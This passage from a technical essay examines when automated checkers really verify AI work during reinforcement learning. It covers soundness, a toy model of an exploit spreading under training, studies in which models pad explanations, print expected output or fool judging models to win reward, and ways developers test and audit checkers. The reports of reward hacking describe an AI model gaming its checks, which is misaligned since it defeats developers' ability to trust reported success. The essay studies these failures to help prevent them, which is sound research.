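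Soundness must hold for every possible prover, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas completeness concerns only one. The false-positive rate is a much weaker guarantee because it is an average over the wrong attempts the current policy happens to write. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws the same distinction between bounding false acceptance for every strategy and bounding only the average error over a set of tasks.

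Soundness holds for every strategy, so repetition can strengthen it. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, allows a dishonest prover to succeed up to a third of the time. If the verifier repeats the protocol 20 times with fresh random questions and accepts only if all 20 succeed, the prover's chance falls to about one in 3.5 billion. Repetition doesn't help the Django tests, because the patch with the truthiness mistake would pass all 20 times.

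The "low noise" property in Wei's list is weaker than soundness too, because it is only a correlation, which training can break.

### A toy model

Suppose a policy writes three kinds of patch. Correct patches make up 20% of the total and pass 90% of the time. Patches with ordinary errors make up 79.9% and pass 5% of the time. The remaining 0.1% use an exploit that always passes and is always wrong. At this point $J$ is about 0.85, so the checker looks good.

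Now let training multiply the share of each kind by $e^{ft}$, where $f$ is its pass rate and $t$ is the amount of training in arbitrary units, and rescale so that the shares add up to 1:

$$x_i(t) = \frac{x_i(0)\,e^{f_i t}}{\sum_j x_j(0)\,e^{f_j t}}$$

| $t$ | Right patches | Exploits | Pass rate | Correlation between passing and being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.22 | +0.82 |
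| 5 | 94% | 0.8% | 0.86 | +0.50 |
| 10 | 99% | 1.3% | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| 30 | 91% | 9% | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| 53 | 50% | 50% | 0.95 | −0.23 |
| 80 | 6% | 94% | 0.99 | −0.31 |

The share of right patches peaks at 98.6% when $t$ is about 9.3, exactly when $J$ reaches zero. By then the ordinary errors have almost disappeared, so nearly every remaining wrong patch is an exploit, and exploits always pass. At $t=10$, 98.5% of the patches that pass are right, but so are 98.6% of all patches, so a pass is no evidence that a patch is right. The developer would have trouble noticing the exploit spread, because the pass rate rises by only one point between $t=10$ and $t=30$ while the exploit's share grows about sevenfold.

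The exploit overtakes the right patches at

$$t = \frac{\ln(0.2/0.001)}{1.0-0.9} \approx 53$$

and by $t \approx 67$ the policy is worse than before training. Rarity gives little protection in this model, because it enters only through a logarithm. An exploit that started a thousand times rarer would draw level at about 122. (In a real run, though, the policy might never sample it.)

If correct patches always passed, the ratio would stay at one exploit for every 200 correct patches. The exploit gains an advantage only because the checker rejects some correct patches, so false negatives, which are fairly harmless on their own, become dangerous when an exploit is available.

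The model simplifies GRPO considerably. It keeps pass rates fixed, although real policies get better at passing honestly. It assumes training can select directly for being right, although a policy can only adopt approaches that are right some of the time. It also leaves out groups, division by the standard deviation, clipping and the KL penalty. The exponential form is also an assumption. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), which uses the same form, calls it an idealization chosen for tractability and says ordinary policy-gradient updates don't follow that path. Under the previous section's equation for shortcuts, in which rare habits spread more slowly, the exploit would take about 40 times as long to catch up if the rate constant were the same. Both equations predict the same eventual winner, but they can't be used to predict how long it will take to win.

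Still, equations of this family describe some real runs quite well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) fitted a single learning constant to one run, then used a replicator equation, the standard equation for evolution by selection, to predict reward gains across 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains correlated at 0.79. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derived the Price equation, a more general result from evolutionary biology, for traits that the reward does not target. The equation's estimates closely tracked the traits of models trained with GRPO.

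### Earlier theory and evidence

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy reward is completely safe to optimize. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies such that one ranks higher under the proxy and the other ranks higher under the true reward. In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any gain on the proxy adds at least one point to the true reward, and the uncounted kitchen can subtract at most one.

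This no longer holds once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, scores higher on the proxy than one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time (0.6 against 0.5), but lower on the true reward (0.6 against 1.5). Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For finite sets of policies, they show that other unhackable proxies always exist. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem lacked, which excludes sets of only two policies.) A language model is a stochastic policy, so the result for all stochastic policies is the relevant one.

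But the theorem shows only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and recommend restricting the policies or limiting the optimization.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried to measure how far optimization can go. Human labels cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The language model's score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose at first and later fell, while its score from the smaller models kept rising.

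They measured optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

which peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, where the policy stays fixed and the reward model picks the best of $n$ outputs, it followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which peaks at $\alpha/2\beta$. They chose the second formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then held up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline came later. The law for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

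Random error could not have caused the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the true score keeps rising with the proxy, but more slowly. If the noise varies as much as the true score, half of each gain in the proxy is a gain in the true score. They attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike the reward model's training data, where its scores no longer track quality. However, they studied learned reward models, not programs that run tests.

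### Selection pressure without training

A checker can lose its value even if nobody trains on it, because choosing the best of many candidates is already a search for whatever passes. Reddy and Karmakar measure this by comparing the candidate that a checker picks from $N$ samples with the one that a perfect checker would pick:

$$\text{Snd@}N = \frac{\text{average true score of the checker's choice}}{\text{average true score of the best choice}}$$

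The experiment used short programs, whose true scores a computer can find by running them. Some checkers were simple models that predicted the score from features of the program's text. Others were Claude models that read Python code without running it.

| Checker | Task | With few candidates | With the most candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak learned model | Synthetic programs, up to 4,096 candidates | 0.94 | 0.32 |
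| Strong learned model | Synthetic programs, up to 4,096 candidates | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MBPP, 2 to 32 candidates | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MBPP, 2 to 32 candidates | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The small drop for Sonnet could be due to chance. All four checkers look good when choosing between a few candidates, and they differ only under optimization pressure.

Reddy and Karmakar preregistered ten predictions for the synthetic programs. Five held, one held partly, three failed, and one relied on an invalid test. The true score of the weak checker's choices levelled off, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096. The researchers had expected it to fall, as it had in a smaller pilot. The strong checker's choices kept improving, from 0.056 to 0.357. The ratio fell because a perfect checker would have gained even more from the extra candidates. Selection therefore wasted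 much of the effort, but in this experiment it did not do the damage the argument might suggest.

The other two failures concerned correlation. If scores follow a bell curve, a checker whose correlation with the truth is $\rho$ should deliver a fraction $\rho$ of the possible gain, and it should need about $N^{1/\rho^2}$ candidates to match a perfect checker that has $N$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $N = 8$, that is 4,096 candidates. The number needed was 8 to 24 times smaller than predicted. The predicted fraction was also wrong. A learned checker with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 0.32 of the perfect checker's score, while language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 0.74. A formula based on rank order later predicted the judges' results with a median error of 4%, though on only 21 problems. For Wei's "low noise", this means that even without training, a high correlation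 is neither necessary nor sufficient for good selection.

Reddy and Karmakar also looked for misleading programs among 32 honest samples per problem. On average, the weak judge scored the most overrated program 0.53 above its true score. When they asked a model to write subtly wrong code, the judge underrated it by 0.21, mainly because most of the code was right. They conclude that the danger comes from selection rather than persuasion. The comparison is not quite fair, since finding the most overrated program requires knowing the true scores. It shows that honest sampling produces plenty of overrated programs for a search to exploit, but it doesn't show that the judge would have picked them.

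They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 400 GRPO updates on MBPP with four sources of reward. One was a simple, frozen reward model, and two others were copies of it refitted every 25 updates on a tenth of the recent attempts. They measured the true score by running the tests.

| Source of reward | Final reward | Best true score | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
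| Refitted on a language model's judgments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Test results | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

The frozen reward model produced the highest reward and by far the lowest true score. But the model trained directly on test results also fell well below its best score, even though its reward was the true score. Something other than a fooled checker must therefore account for part of the decline in every row. The table covers only one random seed. The prediction that the reward model's measured error on the tested attempts would signal exploitation also failed, since that error's rank correlation with the gap between reward and true score was only 0.06.

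### Objections to the strict argument

Checking with a program largely solves the problem of reward hacking when the program's criterion is the whole goal, for example when somebody wants a proof of a formal statement that is known to be the right one. Some researchers make the claim more broadly. Gupta and Joshi cite a survey that presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker, and a paper that calls exact answer matching unhackable. These claims are right about the program's own criterion, since code that does not compile will not pass a compiler, but they overlook that the criterion can differ from the goal. The models that listed trains instead of finding a rule got past a program that worked exactly as written. On tool-use tasks graded by scripts, 13 leading models exploited the graders at rates between 0% and 22.3%.

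Others make the opposite objection, that the strict argument rules out everything. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) accepts approximate soundness because perfect soundness is impractical when the verifier is a neural network. Programs have weak points too. Reddy and Karmakar note that running tests still requires trusting the sandbox and the measuring equipment. None of the misleading programs they found attacked these, but they do not expect that to last as models improve. If "can be fooled" means fooled by some conceivable attempt, almost no checker that developers use counts as verification, and the word "verification" no longer helps anyone choose between checkers.

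Fallible checkers also often work. Gemma 4 26B trained medical and legal models nearly as well as the best judge available, and leaky Python tests reduced performance by only 0.2 points. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a policy, while judges at or below 81% made it worse. These results are compatible with the premises, because a run that ends before an exploit spreads looks like the toy model at $t=5$. But they show that a checker can be useful for training even if some attempt could fool it.

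### A relative definition

A more useful definition says that a checker verifies a task for a given starting policy and a given amount of optimization. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy, $B$ the amount of optimization, and $\Pi(\pi_0, B)$ the set of policies that training could produce within that amount. The checker verifies the task if right attempts still usually pass and

$$a(\pi) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } \pi \text{ in } \Pi(\pi_0, B)$$

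where $a(\pi)$ is the false-positive rate on the attempts of policy $\pi$, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest rate that the developer can accept.

*Prover-Verifier Games* limits the dishonest provers to models from the same family as the honest one. Cryptographers made a similar concession when they defined arguments, which are interactive proofs that need to be sound only against provers with limited computing power.

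Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make distance from the starting policy part of the guarantee. Their proxy only has to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and they speak of reward hacking when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes until the controlled cars learn to block the on-ramps. They prove that

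$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\tilde R$ are the gains in true and proxy reward, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are their standard deviations under the base policy, and $r$ is the correlation. The term $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved, and it grows very quickly when something rare becomes common. In the toy model, with each kind's pass rate as the proxy, $\chi^2$ is 3.5 at $t=5$ and 251 at $t=53$. The theorem guarantees at least 88% right patches at $t=5$, and stops guaranteeing any improvement at about $t=67$, which is when the improvement does in fact run out.

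In five test environments, optimizing the proxy without regularization always left the true reward below the base policy's. With a penalty on $\chi^2$ divergence from the base policy, the best setting beat the base policy in all five. Beating the base policy is a weaker guarantee than verification, because a policy can keep doing so long after passing the checker has stopped being evidence of a correct solution.

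The relative definition handles the awkward cases better than the strict one. With $\varepsilon$ at 20%, the toy checker counts as verification until $t \approx 5.3$, when 95% of the patches are right, even though an exploit that always works exists throughout. The checker that accepted anything containing "python" fails for the Qwen3 model that learned to write the word, but not for the older Qwen model that never wrote it. The definition also needs a probability, because luck partly determines which policies training reaches. The judge, for example, ruined five of ten otherwise identical runs.

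A checker does not verify a model's work once the model has learned during training to fool it, because a pass no longer shows that the work is correct. This holds even if the checker was accurate on the untrained model's outputs and takes few resources to run.

No fallible checker verifies a task once and for all. The same test suite may be verification in a short training run but not in a longer one, or for one company's model but not another's. There is also no common unit for the amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same gain, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A larger policy did not reach the peak sooner in their experiments, but they tried only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model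 deliberately.

The definition is also hard to apply in advance, because nobody can list the policies that a run might reach. A developer has to estimate $a(\pi)$ from samples, which requires a more trustworthy way than the checker to tell right attempts from wrong ones.

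## Testing a checker before training on it

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) asked whether testing a checker on its own can predict how training against it will end. They chose a task with a trustworthy way to tell right attempts from wrong ones, which most tasks lack.

### A task with a computable intended reward

The task is to explain the decisions of access-control policies, the rules a computer system uses to allow or block requests. Each request has ten features, such as the tool it uses, the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. Each feature has at most 12 possible values, and there are 124,416 combinations in total, few enough for a program to list the policy's decision on every one.

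The model receives a request, the policy and the decision, and explains in two to four sentences why the policy led to that decision. A good explanation names exactly the features that settled the decision. To find them, a program holds some features fixed and tries every combination of values for the rest. If the decision never changes, the fixed features are sufficient. If dropping any one of them would also allow the decision to change, they form a minimal sufficient reason. With ten features, there are only 1,024 sets to try.

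The intended reward then follows from two numbers. Precision, $P$, is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall, $R$, is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, using whichever reason fits best. The true score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was 3/8, its recall was 1, and its score was 0.55.

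Arunkumar and colleagues then damaged this exact checker in seven ways, each modelled on a shortcut or mistake that developers make in practice:

- The outcome-only checker looks at whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency checker rewards citing enough features to settle the decision, however many irrelevant ones come with them.
- The recall-only checker uses $R$ and ignores $P$.
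- The noisy checker misreads whether the explanation cites a feature, at random, 5%, 15% or 30% of the time.
- The coarse checker can't tell related features apart, such as different kinds of sensitive content.
- The stale checker uses a policy with one rule missing.
- In the last version, a language model decides which features the explanation cites.

### Selection error and the sign of the gap

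To test a checker without any training, the researchers generated explanations from templates that control exactly which features each one cites. The six types of explanation give a minimal reason, give half of it, cite every feature, state only the decision, state the wrong decision, or cite only irrelevant features. The researchers then computed two measures.

Selection error is the probability that the checker gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations with different true scores, counting a tie as half an error. The signed gap is the checker's score minus the true score, averaged over explanations. A checker with a positive gap is optimistic, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic.

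Suppose three features settle a decision. The sufficiency checker's scores in the second and fourth rows are invented for the example.

| Explanation | True score | Sufficiency checker |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the three features | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cites one of the three | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Cites all ten features | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Cites none | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Four explanations make six pairs. The checker ranks four pairs correctly, gives the same score to the good explanation and the one that cites everything, and wrongly scores the one that cites everything above the one that cites a single relevant feature. The selection error is (0.5 + 1)/6 = 0.25. The signed gap is (0 + 0.10 + 0.54 + 0.50)/4, or about +0.285, so this checker is optimistic.

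A checker can have a large gap and no selection error. If it scores every explanation 0.3 too low, the gap is −0.3, but the ranking is still perfect and GRPO computes the same advantages as it would from accurate scores. The outcome-only checker, by contrast, gives the same score to every explanation that states the right decision, so most comparisons are ties and its selection error is close to 0.5.

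### Four outcomes of training

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each checker. The exact checker also scored every rollout, but its scores did not affect the updates. Before training, the model's true score on new policies was 0.731. The table gives the score after training, on 96 requests, with two values where the researchers used two random seeds.

| Checker | Selection error | Signed gap | True score after training |
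|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

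With the sufficiency checker, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In the first run, the checker's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations also became slightly shorter, so a developer who watched only their length would have missed the padding. The recall-only checker also led to padding, and its final score was 0.974 while the true score was 0.692.

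The outcome-only checker gave nearly every rollout full marks for stating the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps had no differences in reward to learn from. The true score drifted down to 0.714.

Errors by the checker weakened the training signal. With a 15% chance of misreading each of the ten features, the checker misreads at least one in about 80% of explanations, and the model ended below its starting score. With the same noise, an earlier version of the training program, which used larger steps and didn't limit the size of the gradient, did far worse and ended at 0.083. The amount of noise that training can tolerate therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the checker.

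The coarse, stale and language-model checkers did little or no harm. The stale one scored explanations more than 0.3 too low by the end of training but still ranked them well enough. One of the two coarse runs lost 0.065 relative to the exact checker, slightly more than the 0.05 the researchers counted as harmless.

Arunkumar and colleagues relate the damage $D$, the true score lost relative to training with the exact checker, to the selection error $s$ and the share $u$ of steps in which rewards differed within the group:

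$$D \approx \beta s u$$

The constant $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, and the researchers advise developers to prefer a pessimistic checker if they have to choose. The data support this advice less clearly than the formula suggests. The checker with 15% noise had a selection error of 0.193 and did 0.223 damage, close to the sufficiency checker's 0.204 and 0.232. Fitting damage to selection error alone gives slopes of about 0.60 for optimistic checkers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, which reverses the order. Optimistic checkers did more harm per informative step, but they also had fewer informative steps.

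The sign of a checker's error is a better guide to whether the developer will notice a problem. The sufficiency checker rated explanations as near-perfect even as they got worse, while the noisy checkers gave scores below the true ones.

### What replicated

The researchers rewrote the training program in another software framework and tried eight more configurations, using Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, and in seven by more than two standard errors. The model cited more features each time, and the other three outcomes also recurred.

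The damage was smaller in the replications, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. In the first replication, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311 for the sufficiency checker and 0.389 for the outcome-only checker, but the actual losses were 0.084 and 0.033. The researchers tested several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable weights, but none accounted for the difference.

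Testing a checker alone can't settle how much harm it will do. With Phi-3.5-mini, the sufficiency checker caused a loss of only 0.017, well within the margin of error. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model for longer on example explanations, the loss rose to 0.087 because the more competent model was better at exploiting the same checker.

The setting is also narrow. No model had more than about 4 billion parameters, and all the evidence of damage comes from one family of artificial policies. The researchers also trained on real policies, but the task was so easy that even the exact checker gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps, and none of the measured damage was distinguishable from zero. The test could detect the weakness to padding because one of its six types of explanation was padded. The result is therefore good evidence only that developers can predict shortcuts they have already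 thought of.

### Start states and reference solutions

Most developers have no exact checker, but they often have two attempts whose quality they know. One is doing nothing, and the other is a reference solution. *UI-Mate* (2026), Tencent's report on an agent that operates computers through the screen, requires every checker to satisfy

$$r(\text{start}) = 0, \qquad r(\text{reference}) = 1$$

Fail-to-pass tests, like the one for the Django bug, meet both conditions by design. *TRON* (2026), which generates visual reasoning tasks, tests its checkers in a similar way, by running them on a correct answer and a fixed wrong one. This test needs no model, takes almost no time, and catches checkers that accept or reject every answer.

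*GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, removes certain behaviours from a working project and requires the tests to fail on those behaviours. This initial failure validates the tests only if the missing behaviours cause it, rather than a broken configuration or an unrelated defect.

Running each attempt several times can reveal random errors. For command-line tasks, *Beam Model Technical Report* describes running the reference solution five times and an empty attempt five times, and requiring the right score every time. Five runs reliably catch only frequent errors. A checker that randomly rejects the reference 10% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing ($0.9^5$), and one that rejects it 2% of the time has a 90% chance. Catching a 2% error rate with 95% probability would take about 150 runs.

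A checker can satisfy both conditions and still have a coverage gap. The Django tests would reject the buggy code and accept the developers' fix even if none of them covered an empty list. The risk is greater when the same author writes both the reference solution and the checker, because both can contain the same misunderstanding. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the work between two AI agents to build 32,112 computer-use tasks. One agent constructs the start and finished states. The other writes the checker from the task description and the two states, without seeing the first agent's scripts, so the checker can't simply retrace the steps that built the finished state. Splitting the work can't fix an ambiguous instruction, so a panel of models also reviews each task and a capable model attempts it.

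### Throwing wrong answers at the checker

The next test is fuzzing, which means feeding a program many awkward inputs to see where it fails. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, starts from tasks with known answers and alters the responses in specific ways, for example by putting the right number in the text but a different one at the end. Each altered response has a label showing whether it is correct. Ray runs each response through a lenient and a strict version of the checker and looks for cases that the lenient one accepts and the strict one rejects.

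Ray planted bugs in the lenient checkers, so their high error rates (56% to 87% of wrong responses accepted) don't show how often real checkers fail. The effects of the repairs are more useful. A lenient code checker accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs, some of which passed only the visible tests, while others just printed the expected text. Requiring the function to return the right value cut the number to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. For calls to software tools, checking the fields' values as well as their names gave the largest single reduction, from 374 of 500 wrong responses accepted to 187.

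Ray also tested existing software. Math-verify, a widely used answer matcher, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the developer asked for. Another program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not parse any of them, so the test doesn't show how it would judge a well-formed but wrong call. A fuzzing report should therefore also give the share of responses that the checker could parse, and the responses should include correct ones in unusual forms.

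*UI-Mate* describes testing a checker with hard negatives and alternative positives. A hard negative is a successful result with one plausible mistake added, which the checker should reject. An alternative positive is a different but valid solution, which the checker should accept. In the Django example, the developers' fix with a truthiness check added would be a hard negative, and a correct fix with a differently worded error message would be an alternative positive. Together they would expose both errors that the hidden tests made on the eight patches in the first section.

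A model can look for errors in a checker that nobody has listed. For terminal tasks, the Beam developers gave an agent a catalogue of known exploits and told it to get full marks with an incomplete or wrong solution. They discarded every task where it succeeded. For bug fixes and similar tasks, a second agent lists the requirements before it sees the hidden tests, then tries to write solutions that pass the tests but violate the requirements. A trick counts against the task only if the policy could discover it from the information it receives.

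If a checker rejects all $n$ wrong attempts in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate is roughly $3/n$. A checker that rejects all of 100 wrong attempts could therefore still accept about 3% of such attempts. This limit applies only to wrong attempts like those in the test, and the policy may produce different ones during training.

### Measuring errors on the policy's own attempts

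Gupta and Joshi propose reporting the checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. To measure these rates, the developer samples attempts, labels them with a method more reliable than the checker, and compares the labels with the checker's verdicts. If 320 of 400 sampled attempts are wrong and the checker accepts 16 of those 320, the estimated false-positive rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 8%.

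The toy model from the previous section shows why the starting measurement isn't enough. There, the untrained policy uses an exploit once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that 400 attempts include at least one exploit is

$$1 - 0.999^{400} \approx 33\%$$

so the sample would probably contain none. By $t=30$, about 36 of 400 attempts would be exploits, and all of them would pass.

The false-positive rate can also be hard to estimate late in training. At $t=10$ in the toy model, only about six of 400 attempts are wrong. A developer can then estimate the share of passing attempts that are wrong much more precisely than the share of wrong attempts that pass.

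Short trial runs can miss exploitation because it may appear only after many steps. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers planted eight biases in judging models. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps, so a 50-step trial would have missed all six. Another study used the policy's own majority answer as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

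Gupta and Joshi caution that the evidence for this kind of shift is still mostly indirect when the checker has a trusted answer key or test suite. Static tests of the checker can work well in such cases. Gupta and Joshi report that checking 16 samples per task predicted where Zhang's Python tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those errors.

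The average gap between a checker's scores and the true scores on the policy's outputs can also mislead. At the start of training in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, the language-model checker gave the policy's explanations an average score of 0.884, compared with a true average of 0.731. The researchers expected the policy to exploit the inflated scores, but selection error had been low in the template test, and training did no harm. A developer who labels the policy's outputs should therefore compare rankings within each group as well as average scores.

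The main items in Gupta and Joshi's protocol are:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Version, answer-extraction settings and share of responses it can process; separately, the grader for the final evaluation |
| Checker errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or $J$ with an interval, at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; attacks on judging models |
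| Training | A trusted score beside the reward; both the best and the final model; success with one attempt and with several; results from several seeds |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; tests newer than the model |
| Data | Audited answer keys; published verdicts and code |

Reporting both the best and the final model shows whether a run improved and then collapsed. Some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, so the comparison runs are needed to show how much of a gain came from information in the reward.

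### Logging a trusted score during training

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the checker's scores and the policy's outputs in the training logs aren't enough to detect exploitation without labels. Two versions of a task could have the same checker, with every passing patch right in one version and some wrong in the other. The checker gives the same scores in both, so training proceeds the same way and produces the same logs. Any alarm based only on those logs therefore goes off equally often in both. A person who reads the patches can do better, but only by using knowledge of what a correct patch looks like, which the logs don't contain.

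The developer therefore needs a trusted score for at least some attempts throughout the run. If each check covers 200 attempts, the measured success rate has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. The difference between two checks has a standard error of up to 5 points, so a fall would have to be about 10 points or more to stand out clearly. Using the same tasks each time reduces this uncertainty. At the price given earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, grading 200 medical answers costs about $27.

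If the trusted score comes from another judging model, it can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that fooled both those judges and the stronger judge used as the standard. One policy reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark this way. Occasional human review or a different kind of checker would make such a shared weakness easier to find.

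Trusted checks can also show in advance whether a planned defence is strong enough. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a reliable checker re-examines some passing attempts and lowers the reward of any exploit it catches. It starts with the groups that have the fewest passes, because a lone pass gets the largest advantage. Before training, the researchers took a fixed sample of attempts and added up the advantages that exploits would still receive after these corrections. If the total is negative, the update should make exploits less common. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of the total correctly predicted whether the defence would suppress exploitation. These included 13 of the 16 runs for which the researchers had registered predictions beforehand.

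## Trading one property for another

A developer who audits only some of the passing attempts gets part of the benefit of a trusted checker for a fraction of the work. Many other designs also give up some of one property to gain more of another, and for some of them the ratio is easy to calculate.

### Adding a second checker

Answer matchers take little compute but reject many right answers, while judging models accept more of them but need more compute and are easier to fool. A cascade runs the matcher first and sends only the answers it rejects to a judging model.

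In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a cascade whose second stage was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned to reply only "True" or "False". This stage added 6% overhead to training. They trained two 7-billion-parameter policies on 5,000 mathematics questions, with and without the second stage. One of their four tests, HardVerify-Math, consists of questions whose answers are hard to check.

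| Policy and test | Matcher only | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all four tests | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Average of the other three | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all four tests | 57.2% | 60.0% |
| HardVerify-Math | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Average of the other three | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Nearly all of the first policy's gain came from HardVerify-Math. Xu and colleagues had also chosen training questions on which the matcher was known to reject right answers, so a cascade would probably help less on an ordinary set. But they graded the other three tests with the matcher, which may have hidden some improvement.

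Huang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model as their second stage, which raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by 25.7%. Like TinyV, their model has 1.5 billion parameters, so the higher overhead probably comes from the reasoning it writes before each verdict. Xu and colleagues tried a version of TinyV that reasons first and found it too slow for training.

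A cascade can increase reward density as well as accuracy. In an earlier run, Xu and colleagues used the matcher alone, and early in training it marked no answer correct in about half of the groups. When two larger language models regraded the same answers, that share fell to 35%.

The price is a higher false-positive rate. Suppose the matcher never accepts a wrong answer and rejects a share $b$ of right ones. If the second stage rescues a share $q$ of those and accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers, $J$ changes by

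$$\Delta J = bq - a$$

With $b$ at 14% and $q$ at 50%, the cascade raises $J$ only if $a$ is below 7%. A policy that learns to fool the second stage can push $a$ far above that, as happened when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs. Consulting the model selectively also avoids fewer model calls than it might seem to. If the policy answers 20% of questions correctly, the matcher rejects 83% of its answers and sends them all to the second stage.

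When the first checker errs mostly by accepting wrong attempts, as test suites do, it makes more sense to recheck the passes. If tests accept 20% of wrong patches and a judge accepts 30% of those, 6% of wrong patches pass both. An exploit also has to get past both checkers. But if each checker rejects 10% of the right patches it sees, together they reject 19%.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) applies selective checking to a finished coding agent instead of a training run. A small model scores each action the agent proposes, and a low score triggers a request for alternatives. This happened on 3.4% of steps, and the agent solved 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 75.5% without the checks, at 9% more cost. When the agent compared alternatives at every step and judged them itself, the cost more than tripled and it solved 75.3%. The gain from selective checking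 is small relative to the margins of error (±1.4 and ±0.9 points), and the cost figure excludes running the small model. The comparison with checking every step is more striking, since the extra checks did not improve the solve rate.

### Votes from several judges

If three judges each err on 10% of attempts, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them err:

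$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

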